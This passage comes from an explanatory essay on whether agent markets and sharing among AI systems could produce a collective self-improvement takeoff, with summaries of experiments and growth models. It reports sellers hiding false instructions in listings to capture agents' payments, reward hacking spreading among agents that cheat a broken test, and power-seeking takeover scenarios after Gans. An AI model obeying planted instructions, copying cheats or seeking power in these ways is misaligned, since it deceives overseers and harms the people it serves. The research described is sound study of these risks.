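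Sellers also need to know who owes them money, which is difficult when an agent can restart under a new name. Google developed a payment protocol with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, in which cryptographically signed "mandates" authorize an agent's purchases. The formats and the means of payment largely exist for ordinary shopping.

Enforcement is further behind. Someone has to be able to punish a buyer who resells a secret or a seller who delivers a faulty one. In Anthropic's trial *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded on behalf of the company's employees. The researchers wrote afterwards that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

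Reputation can give sellers some reason to treat buyers well. Miller and Drexler imagined a reviewing service that buys from sellers, posing as an ordinary customer, then sells its findings. Sellers who can't tell the reviewer from anyone else have to treat every customer well. This works better for a service that people buy repeatedly than for a training method, which a buyer needs only once and which may take months to show its value.

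Computers can also prevent some kinds of cheating that a court could only punish. Miller and Drexler described an "opaque box", a sealed computer that erases its decryption key if anyone tries to open it. A customer could run a program inside the box without being able to read or copy the program.

### Paying for what you have already seen

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a difficulty with selling information. Suppose one AI has found a trick that cuts the cost of training by a tenth. A second AI won't pay until it knows the trick is good. But once it has read the description, it has the trick and no longer needs to pay.

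Hiding the trick until the buyer pays doesn't solve the problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that buyers who can't tell good information from bad will offer only an average price. Sellers with the best information leave because that price is less than their information is worth. The average quality then falls, which lowers the price and drives out more sellers, until only worthless information is on sale. Economists call this the market for lemons, after George Akerlof's paper on used cars.

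AI buyers could get around the problem by forgetting the information they decide not to buy. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. Each buying agent had a question to answer and a budget. It read the passages on offer, paid for the useful ones, and forgot the rest. Buyers produced better answers when they could inspect passages before buying than when they had to choose by details such as the title.

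However, the marketplace could guarantee that buyers forgot because it controlled their memories, whereas an AI running on its owner's computers could save a copy of what it inspected. To prevent this, the two sides would have to let a third party run the inspection, or do it inside something like the opaque box. Even then, a buyer that forgot the trick but remembered that it was worth $10 million would know that a large saving was possible, and roughly where to look.

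A seller can sometimes prove that a method works without revealing it, by using it to train a model that the buyer can test. But the buyer has to trust the test, because a seller could make a worthless method look good with something like the answer key that Li and colleagues found in one skill.

### Experiments with agent markets

Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, simulated markets in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one market, customers ordered particular Mexican dishes from restaurants with particular amenities, and in another they hired building contractors. A customer's agent did well if it found a business that met every requirement at a low price.

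When the system gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and market, which gave fast sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slow ones.

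A market like that would reward the first seller to respond, even if another offered a better improvement a few seconds later. Some sellers also hid false instructions in their descriptions, and they often received all of GPT-4o's payments, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. Later agents may well choose more carefully, since the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier and could not learn from past purchases.

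Anthropic ran a market for real goods in December 2025. Each of 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and received a budget of $100. Their agents haggled on their behalf without consulting them again and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two versions, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

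Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If the same thing happened in a market for improvements, both sides could gain from every trade while the stronger AI steadily pulled ahead.

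In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 AI agents, five from each of five AI models, traded work. Each agent had one of five sets of skills, such as coding or data science, and could both hire other agents and work for them. The 234 tasks came from existing AI tests. Agents made sealed bids, and the hirer had to pay at least half of the winning bid but could withhold the rest if it judged the result unsatisfactory.

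When agents could trade, each completed task yielded 1.58 times as much value, after subtracting the cost of computing, as when they had to do all their own work. Neither this figure nor the similar one per dollar of computing measures how much work got done in total. The agents had to trade in bulk because bidding, choosing and checking used too much computing for a single-task contract to be worthwhile. The main experiments used batches of ten tasks.

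Payment was unreliable. Hirers underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was objectively good enough. They recognized excellent work and complete failures, but their payments for partly successful work had little to do with its quality. Agents that paid in full more often tended to end up richer, which suggests that reputation did some good.

Liu and colleagues also told agents which model family they were dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. AIs from the same family can already share what they have learned more easily than others can. If they also prefer to trade with each other, improvements may spread mainly within one company's models.

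Agents may not need much encouragement to trade. In experiments reported in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed scarce resources to keep running began to produce and exchange them without any economic instructions.

But these agents all bought meals, snowboards, passages of text or finished work, not improvements to themselves. Liu and colleagues deliberately made skills impossible to transfer. Some agent platforms are adding markets for skills, and agents already use free skill files, which is trade in the broad sense. There is no good evidence yet that agents choose and pay for lasting improvements to themselves.

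### Designing the market in advance

If such a market appears, it may be unplanned. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask whether people build an agent economy deliberately or it emerges on its own, and how easily money and problems can move between it and the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to a large, unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one. They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

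One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents. People would supervise its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crisis among the agents would spread less easily. This supervision could also slow a group of AIs trying to spend its earnings on chips. A completely sealed economy would be useless, though, and no single company can decide how open the whole system is.

Another proposal is to give every user's agent the same budget and let the agents bid for computing power, data and specialized tools. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such an auction fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would make it harder for a rich owner to buy up everything useful, but some agents would still be better at bidding than others, as the bicycle sale suggests.

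Tomašev and colleagues also want every agent that contributes to a result to get credit. If one agent answers a question with help from a second, which relied on a third, all three should earn something. This would give agents a reason to share useful discoveries. Credit would be hard to divide in AI research, where a new model may combine hundreds of changes and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

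### When a leader would stop selling

An AI project with a valuable improvement can do better than put it on the market, at least in some circumstances. Hoffman considers four things that can happen to it:

| What happens to the improvement | Whom it favors |
|---|---|
| The project sells it as a technology | Many projects, since anyone with money can buy what the leader has |
| The project keeps it for its own use | One leader, since rivals have to rediscover it |
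| The project keeps it secret but rents out the AI | Many projects, if rivals can hire the AI to help build their own |
| It leaks | Many projects, since rivals can work on methods they know to be effective |

Selling improvements favors equality among projects only while growth is slow enough for buyers to respond. If returns rise very quickly, one project could own most of the economy before the others adjust.

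Normally, a project has reason to improve its AI only until further improvement costs more than it earns. Hoffman compares this with restaurants, where a chain with thousands of branches might hire a specialist to save half a cent on each sale, but a single restaurant would not. While such a limit on worthwhile improvement holds, projects that are behind gain by catching up to it, and the leader gains nothing by going further. The limit rises as the economy grows.

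The leader's incentives change if improving its AI always pays better than any other investment and the project has grown too large to finance the work by borrowing. It then earns most in the long run by becoming as capable as possible, so it may use all of its AI's output to improve that AI. Hoffman thinks rivals might never catch up if each improvement also made the next one more rewarding. Finding out whether returns behave like that would require studying research rather than trade.

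Hanson objected that a project that hides its gains gives up the income from selling them. But a project can avoid much of this loss by renting out last year's model and keeping the newest one for its own research, so that customers help fund a lead they can't see.

Fear might lead companies to stop trading improvements before it became profitable to stop. A company that believes the winner will take everything has a reason to hoard its improvements, and so does a company that doubts this but thinks a rival may believe it. Secrecy makes this worse, because companies also have to worry about projects they have never heard of. Projects that don't expect to win have a reason to share instead. They could pool their discoveries, advance faster than those outside the pool, and require members to keep sharing.

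### What AI companies do now

The leading companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights and training methods to themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition as one reason. The large American companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own.

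The dispute shows a weakness in the 1988 plan. Miller and Drexler expected a service to keep its knowledge private for a time, but training a model on another model's answers can transfer some of that knowledge. Renting out a language model therefore leaks its knowledge gradually. A company can reduce the leak by watching for suspicious customers or showing less of the model's reasoning, but it can't stop it entirely without giving up its customers.

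Other companies, including Alibaba and Meta, have given away the weights of some of their models. Anyone can build on these, so the industry as a whole is far from closed. But owners of the most advanced systems are much more willing to sell the use of their AI than the means of improving one. They also use part of its output for their own research, as OpenAI does. A company can therefore sell its AI and use it for research at the same time, unlike Hoffman's leader, which stops serving customers altogether.

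### An AI with employees of its own

So far the owners have made the decisions. An AI that made its own decisions might also be wary of the AIs it dealt with. The economist Joshua Gans explored this possibility using a standard thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, its only goal.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts with a model in which the strong take what the weak own. The AI can use resources to become stronger. If the next stronger person always owns more than the AI must use to overpower them, the AI keeps gaining strength until it owns everything.

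Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that it can become more powerful only by employing one that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip AI now faces the same problem that people faced when they switched it on. The power-seeking AI would have different aims, would want more resources than the paperclip AI could spare, and would be strong enough to take them. It would use everything to gain more power and make no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches on the power-seeking AI.

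Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could restrain its employee by ordering it to stop after gaining enough power. The employee could never be certain that it had enough, so it would always have some reason to continue.

The paperclip AI would still employ AIs that do research. These don't gain power directly, so the paperclip AI could withhold resources from them if they misbehaved, and they would have the same reason as their employer not to create a dangerous AI. Gans's argument therefore allows a group of AIs to keep improving one another. Gans concludes that such AIs would have to get their resources through voluntary trade, and that people could not end up worse off. The second claim goes too far, because a worker can lose a job to a cheaper competitor even when all trade is voluntary.

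The argument also assumes that research can be clearly separated from power. An AI that studies software security learns how to break into computers, and one that designs better AIs may produce something stronger than its employer. A cautious AI might therefore refuse to employ capable researchers or to install improvements bought from strangers. This would slow a collective takeoff, but only if the AIs understood the danger and could wait without falling too far behind less cautious rivals.

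Gans accepts that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals. The argument could also fail if the AI can employ exact copies of itself, because a copy with the same aims would have no reason to act against it. It is unclear whether copies would keep the same aims after months of different work.

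## Does exchange make a group of AIs improve itself?

Agents do not become better agents by trading meals or finished work. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test more directly whether AI systems improve when they share what they find. Their results are easy to misread, because a group uses more computing than one agent and should do better even if its members never communicate. Ten people guessing separately at a riddle are more likely to produce a right answer than one person is.

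### Equal budgets

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, corrected for this. They counted the tokens that a group wrote while solving a problem and worked out how many independent agents the same tokens would pay for. They then compared the group with three increasingly strong rivals:

- one agent working alone
- a majority vote among the independent agents
- the independent agents, with a problem counted as solved if even one of them gets it right

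Giving the independent agents credit whenever any one of them is right is very generous. If each has a chance p of solving a problem, at least one of n agents solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Six agents that are each right 20 percent of the time would score 74 percent, although in practice somebody would have to pick out the right answer. No method of choosing among their answers can beat that score, so a group that beats it must have gained something from exchange. The budget doesn't count the tokens that agents read, which somewhat favors groups that send each other long messages.

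### When agents have something to tell each other

Exchange did not help when every agent saw the same question. He and colleagues tried three existing ways of organizing a group on six sets of problems, including science questions, software repairs and mathematical proofs. None beat a majority vote of equal cost. On a set of graduate-level science questions, groups of four agents that debated or used a shared message board did not reliably beat even a single agent.

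The results were very different when the agents held different facts. In a test called HiddenBench, four agents choose among three options. The facts they all have point to a wrong option, but their private facts point to the right one when combined. Agents that passed on their private facts word for word chose correctly 96 percent of the time. When agents worked independently on the same budget, at least one of them was right only about 65 percent of the time. Agents that debated for two rounds were right only 69 percent of the time, because they drew conclusions from the few facts they had and then adopted each other's conclusions.

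A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94 percent. Exchange therefore made up for the way the researchers had divided the facts, but added little else. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives the theoretical reason. An agent's messages cannot hold more information about the answer than the material it wrote them from, so an agent that sees all the material has at least as much information as one that reads summaries of it.

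This assumes that one agent can take in all the information. He and colleagues also used questions whose answers were scattered across many documents, and allowed each agent only 12 actions. When three agents divided up the reading and a fourth combined their findings, the group answered 93 percent of the questions. When agents worked independently, at least one of them was right on about 17 percent. The gap is wide partly because the researchers kept only questions that a lone agent mostly failed.

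Agents that start with the same information can also come to know different things as they work. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. Teams of identical Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents posted their findings in a shared folder. Teams of five completed the games 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five independent agents. It took 33 independent agents to match the team, and they wrote 4.9 times as many tokens. In one game, all 64 solo attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time.

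The benefit was uneven. Teams completed only four of the 25 games, and in seven games they got less far than independent agents. Independent agents were also ahead when each had written fewer than about 400,000 tokens, because coordinating had not yet saved the teams as much work as it took. Park and colleagues think exchange helps most when agents can check whether a teammate's discovery is better than their own. In ARC-AGI-3, they can check by seeing whether it gets them to the next level. On a set of computer tasks without such clear feedback, two agents working together did no better than two separate attempts.

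Park and colleagues also gave agents a small AI research task. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4 percent accurate. Together they reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best known human version. Exchange produced better AI software in this case, although the program was tiny and the agents did not use it to improve themselves. A better model can also make more difference than teamwork. Park and colleagues note that the newer GPT-6 Astra easily succeeds at the games that defeated most of their teams.

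### Groups that train their successors

He and colleagues then tested whether a group could improve its own next generation. They started with four copies of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. In each round, the group worked on new problems and an automatic check picked out its good work. The researchers then trained the model on that work. The new version replaced the old one only if it did better on problems that no earlier round had used. Unlike a written skill or a new tool, this training changes the model's weights.

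| Task | How the check picks good work | Score at the start | Score at the end | Rounds that produced a better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to stack blocks (PlanBench) | A simulator tests each plan | 61.3% | 95.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Combining private facts (HiddenBench) | The answer matches what the untrained model says when it has every fact | 50.9% | 88.6% | 5 of 8 |
| Playing the cooperative card game Hanabi | The group's best game out of four | 0 out of 25 | 4.5 out of 25 | 6 of 10 |

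On each task, the researchers accepted four to six versions in a row, each better than the one before. The clearest evidence that exchange mattered comes from the task of combining private facts. In one run, the researchers also trained agents on their own solo work, with the same limits on data. Those agents improved too, but stayed far behind the group. In a related experiment, the agents learned to share information better rather than to reason better. After one round of training, the group gained 17.7 percentage points on problems that its members could solve alone, while a single agent with all the facts was no more accurate than before, at about 93 percent.

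The planning result is weaker evidence about exchange. A single agent's success rate rose from 42 to 77 percent over the same four generations, but nobody tested whether solo training would have done as well. Some of the improvement may also have come from shorter thinking, since the model hit its length limit in 60 percent of its calls at the start and 27 percent by the end.

The gains soon shrank. On new planning problems, the four generations improved by 29.5, 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points. In Hanabi, the biggest gain was 2.4 points, and the last three were between 0.1 and 0.2, barely above the measurement uncertainty. He and colleagues explain that a group learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. As it improves, more of the problems become easy, and it learns nothing from those. They conclude that a self-improving group needs a source of new problems at the edge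 of its ability as much as a way to train.

This explanation fits the planning task, where the group was running out of problems it couldn't solve. It fits Hanabi less well, because a group that scores 4.5 out of 25 has plenty left to learn. The check may have been part of the problem in Hanabi. It had removed every uncertain play from the training games, so early versions of the group lost fewer lives by playing fewer cards.

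The check used for combining facts accepts an answer if the untrained model would give the same one with all the facts, so the group learns to recover that model's judgment and has no reason to go beyond it. To keep improving, a group would need new problems and a reliable way to tell when it had solved them.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and let agents rewrite the software around it. The best-known example is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which starts with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, an agent studies records of its own failures, proposes a change to its code and makes it. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. Any archived agent, even one with a low score, can be the starting point for a later round, because a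 change that doesn't help at first may lead to one that does.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real Python projects, up from 20 percent for the original agent. Most of the changes were practical, such as letting the agent replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or try a problem several times and choose its best attempt.

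Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first, but progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at finding further improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires. However, the agents controlled only part of the process, because they could not change the procedure that decided which of them to modify next. One run took about two weeks.

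Each agent in that system learns only from its own branch of the family tree. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let two agents at a time share their code changes, failed attempts and test results before each rewrote itself. With the same number of agents, sharing led to a score of 71.0 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7 percent for isolated branches. The researchers identified nine tools that had driven the improvement. The best agent in the sharing group had eight of them, and the best isolated agent had five. The four that the isolated agent lacked had also appeared in its system, but on branches it could not learn from.

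Sharing also helped agents recover from damage. When the researchers planted a bug in an agent's software, the agent fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average if it could learn from a healthy partner, but needed five if it was isolated.

Two later systems extended sharing among agents. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, noticed that the agents in one population could solve nine more of 60 tasks between them than the best agent could alone. They had a model compare how all the agents had handled a task and used the comparison to improve one agent. This worked better than sharing between two agents, and it used 36 percent fewer tokens on SWE-bench. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent learn from how an agent on another branch had approached the same task. They then removed this feature to see how much it contributed.

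| Comparison | Test | Less sharing | More sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated branches or pairs that share (Weng and colleagues) | SWE-bench | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| | Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Pairs or the whole population (Yan and colleagues) | SWE-bench | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| | Polyglot | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Without or with learning across branches (*Mendel Gödel Machine*) | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 74.6% | 93.2% |

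Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The three studies used different models, so scores are comparable only within a row. Small differences also mean little. In the last study, an older method that lacked learning across branches scored 77.9 percent, about three points more than the new method with that feature removed. But methods with more sharing scored higher in every comparison. In the study by Yan and colleagues, which repeated each method two or three times, the worst run with more sharing beat the best run with less.

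In all of these systems, the agents improved their software but not the model. Their tools also help other models, so an owner could sell them. The best agent from the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not been developed with, from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. But better tools can only help a model use the abilities it already has. Zhang and colleagues left the next step, having agents rewrite the code that trains the model, to future work.

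### Copies make the same mistakes

Combining forecasts adds little when the forecasters make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market in which ten agents, all running the same model, bet on the answers to questions. A group of N agents is worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent forecasters, where r is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Here r was 0.68, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent.

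Mixing models helps, but not much. In the same study, errors from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten such agents would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would appear among any forecasters, since an event nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

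A collective takeoff faces a dilemma because copies of one model can pass abilities to each other most easily but have the least to teach. Separate experience gives the copies more to teach, as the ARC-AGI-3 teams showed. But pooling that experience does not remove a blind spot they all share, so they could agree on a mistake and build on it.

### The price of talking

Messages use up tokens that agents could have spent on thinking. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for how many tokens remain for each turn. If K agents talk for T rounds with a total budget of B tokens, and instructions and old messages take up C tokens per agent, each agent has (B − KC) / (KT) tokens per turn. With a budget of 12,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of overhead per agent, four agents that talk for three rounds have about 670 tokens per turn, compared with 11,000 for one agent working alone.

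Agents that organize themselves can use even more tokens. In one HiddenBench experiment, He and colleagues allowed each agent to read only one message, but let agents give this allowance away. In about a third of the runs with one Qwen model, a single agent collected enough allowances to read everything and became a hub. Accuracy rose from 50 to 68 percent, but the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, with about two-thirds of those tokens going to negotiation and waiting. Hubs were rare or absent among the five other models tested.

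The same Qwen model could avoid much of this overhead by planning ahead. When it wrote instructions for the group from the rules alone, it described the same kind of hub, and groups that followed the instructions were right 88 percent of the time and used less than half as many tokens. The two sets of runs were not perfectly matched, but the difference is large. A group of AIs might therefore improve by organizing itself better, but it can't save more tokens than it was using to coordinate.

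### How cheating spreads

Agents that copy whatever works will also copy cheating if it goes unpunished. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and always rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

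Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could read a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Approval made cheating more common, but agents often copied cheats that the system had not approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, and that the file also shows them a method that works when every honest solution fails.

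Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Agents could see the code of six neighbors, but not whether the system had accepted it. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

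Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent, so most of the effect did not pass through the notes.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet judged, but 82 percent copied one that it had already accepted. Copying also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

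All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately broken test, so the figures do not measure how often groups of agents cheat in real work. But a self-improving group depends on tests to decide which changes to keep, so a trick that passes the test without being a real improvement could spread like one, as happened at the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe.

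### From better scores to a takeoff

These experiments give fairly good evidence that agents can improve by sharing what they learn, and that they improve more than isolated agents do. For a takeoff, each improvement would also have to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. None of the studies measured whether this happens, and in the groups that trained their successors, the gains mostly got smaller.

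Weng and colleagues reported one possible sign of compounding. Their sharing group pulled further ahead in the later rounds, perhaps because it had more discoveries to combine by then. But both systems they compared had switched to a stronger Claude model partway through, so we can't tell how much of the late improvement came from sharing.

Shrinking gains on small tasks are only weak evidence against a takeoff. An agent that solves 97 percent of a fixed set of exercises has almost no room left to improve on them, even if it could still improve at other tasks. The budgets were also small. One run by Weng and colleagues cost about $13,000, mostly for testing the agents. AI research has many more unsolved problems, and a better training method could improve the model itself, though each new method would take far longer to test.

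The self-rewriting experiments also involved no trade between separate owners. One team ran all the agents, and its software decided which records each agent saw. No agent had to find a partner, agree on a price or protect its secrets. The results therefore apply at least as well to one company improving its own agents as to an economy of many companies.

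## How fast could the gains compound?

A few simple equations help to separate the things that would set the pace of improvement if AIs did real AI research.

### Effort and difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed that an AI's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. In symbols, dI/dt = E/D, where I is intelligence, E is effort, and D is difficulty, measured as the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

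While people do the research, E depends mainly on how many of them there are. Once the AI does nearly all of it, E rises with the AI's intelligence, I, and we can choose units so that E = I. The rate of improvement is then I/D, so the shape of growth depends on how D changes as the AI gets smarter. The table starts each case at I = 1.

| Difficulty | Rate of improvement | Growth | I at time 0.5 | I at time 0.9 |
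|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with intelligence (D = I) | 1 | Steady | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Stays the same (D = 1) | I | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (D = 1/I) | I² | Runaway | 2.0 | 10 |

In the runaway case, the variable I would reach infinity at time 1. Halfway to that time, the three curves are still fairly close together, so it is hard to tell from early progress which one an AI is on. Bostrom mentioned Moore's law, the steady doubling of what computer chips can do, as a possible example of falling difficulty. But he acknowledged that chipmakers have also put in more and more resources to keep it going.

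Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity, since some limit would make the equation stop fitting first. One such limit is the time an AI needs to design, train and test its successor. However large the gains, capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date unless these rounds keep shortening quickly enough. Ord describes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would be over within four years.

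In practice, a round of improvement probably can't be shorter than some minimum time. Ord thinks progress might then speed up as AIs take over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and eventually level off. The minimum depends on what the AI is improving. An agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train the base model takes months, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else about the AI changes.

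Intelligence also has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved fairly steadily on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Many later models avoid the problem by tracking how much compute an AI needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Buying hardware and making software

Hoffman extended Bostrom's rule to an AI that can trade. The AI's intelligence is I = H^a × S^b, where H is its hardware and S is its software. The exponents a and b measure how much each input matters, so doubling the hardware multiplies intelligence by 2^a. The AI can buy hardware but has to write its own software, so it spends part of its effort earning money for hardware and the rest improving its software.

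The best share of effort for software is b/(a + b). If the two inputs matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on software, and if software matters three times as much, it should spend three-quarters. Growth is exponential when a + b = 1, slower when the sum is smaller, and runaway when it is larger. The best split stayed the same when Hoffman assumed that the AI's work earned more each year or that the price of hardware kept falling.

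Suppose a and b are both 1/2, and all the constants and starting values are 1. An AI that trades puts half its effort into each input, so H, S and I stay equal, and each grows at the rate I/2. Intelligence is therefore e^(t/2) at time t, which is e^5, or about 148, after 10 units of time.

An AI that never trades puts all its effort into its software, S, while its hardware stays at 1. Its intelligence is √S, and S grows at the rate √S. Solving this gives S = (1 + t/2)², so its intelligence is 1 + t/2, which reaches 6 after 10 units of time.

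The gap is small at first. After one unit of time, the AI that trades is at 1.65 and the AI that doesn't is at 1.5. The one without trade falls behind because each software improvement adds less when the hardware never changes. If b were 1, it would grow exponentially on its original chips. If b were greater than 1, it would grow faster than exponentially, which later writers call a software intelligence explosion.

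The model may overstate the benefit of trade in a short takeoff, because the AI can buy any amount of hardware at once without driving up the price. If chips took a year to arrive and software improvements took a week, the curve without trade would be the better guide for most of that year. The AI in the model trades with the outside economy for chips, so its success is not evidence that AIs gain by trading improvements with one another.

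An AI may not need to earn the money for its hardware. Hoffman noted that if a project can borrow enough, the loans can pay for hardware while the AI works entirely on software. AI companies already do something similar, since investors fund much of their spending, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

### When partners build on each other's work

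Exchange among AIs matters most if it lets one improvement lead to several others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eleven AIs share everything they find. Each improvement leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements in the same AI and 0.05 in each of the other ten.

An AI on its own would get 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5 improvements in total, before the process died out. In the group, each improvement leads to 0.6 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.1 others. This is above the critical value of 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, so the group takes off even though no AI would alone. After 50 rounds, the group makes about 117 (1.1^50) times as many new improvements per round as it did at the start. That takes 50 days if a round lasts a day and just over four years if it lasts a month, so the same feedback could produce a hard or a soft takeoff.

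Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If each partner gained 0.03 instead of 0.05, the total would be 0.9, and after fifty rounds the flow of improvements would fall to about half a percent of its starting level.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proves a general version of this result. For one developer, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if χ*a*/σ is above 1. Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A network of developers can be above 1 as a whole even if every member is below it.

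In Burtsev's basic model, extra money or staff speeds up progress but doesn't move a developer across the threshold. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the gains compound, because the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most χa/σ per cycle, regardless of effort. If χa/σ is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows by at most 21 percent a year.

Burtsev simulated three networks and measured the time until the first developer reached human-level AI and then superintelligence. Research effort is relative to a standard level of 1.

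| Network | Exchange between developers | Research effort | Cycle length | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | Uneven | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open network gets from human level to superintelligence fastest, although it puts in the least effort. But Burtsev chose all these values to illustrate the model, and the open network does well because he assumed strong exchange within it. Nobody has measured how much one company's improvements raise another's research productivity.

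The simulations also suggest that feedback from AI to AI research can speed progress without crossing the threshold. Burtsev's standard scenario reaches superintelligence in 96 years with no feedback and in 74 years with feedback that never crosses the threshold. Stronger feedback crosses it only for a time, because research eventually becomes too hard, but the developer keeps its gains.

### When sharing only adds speed

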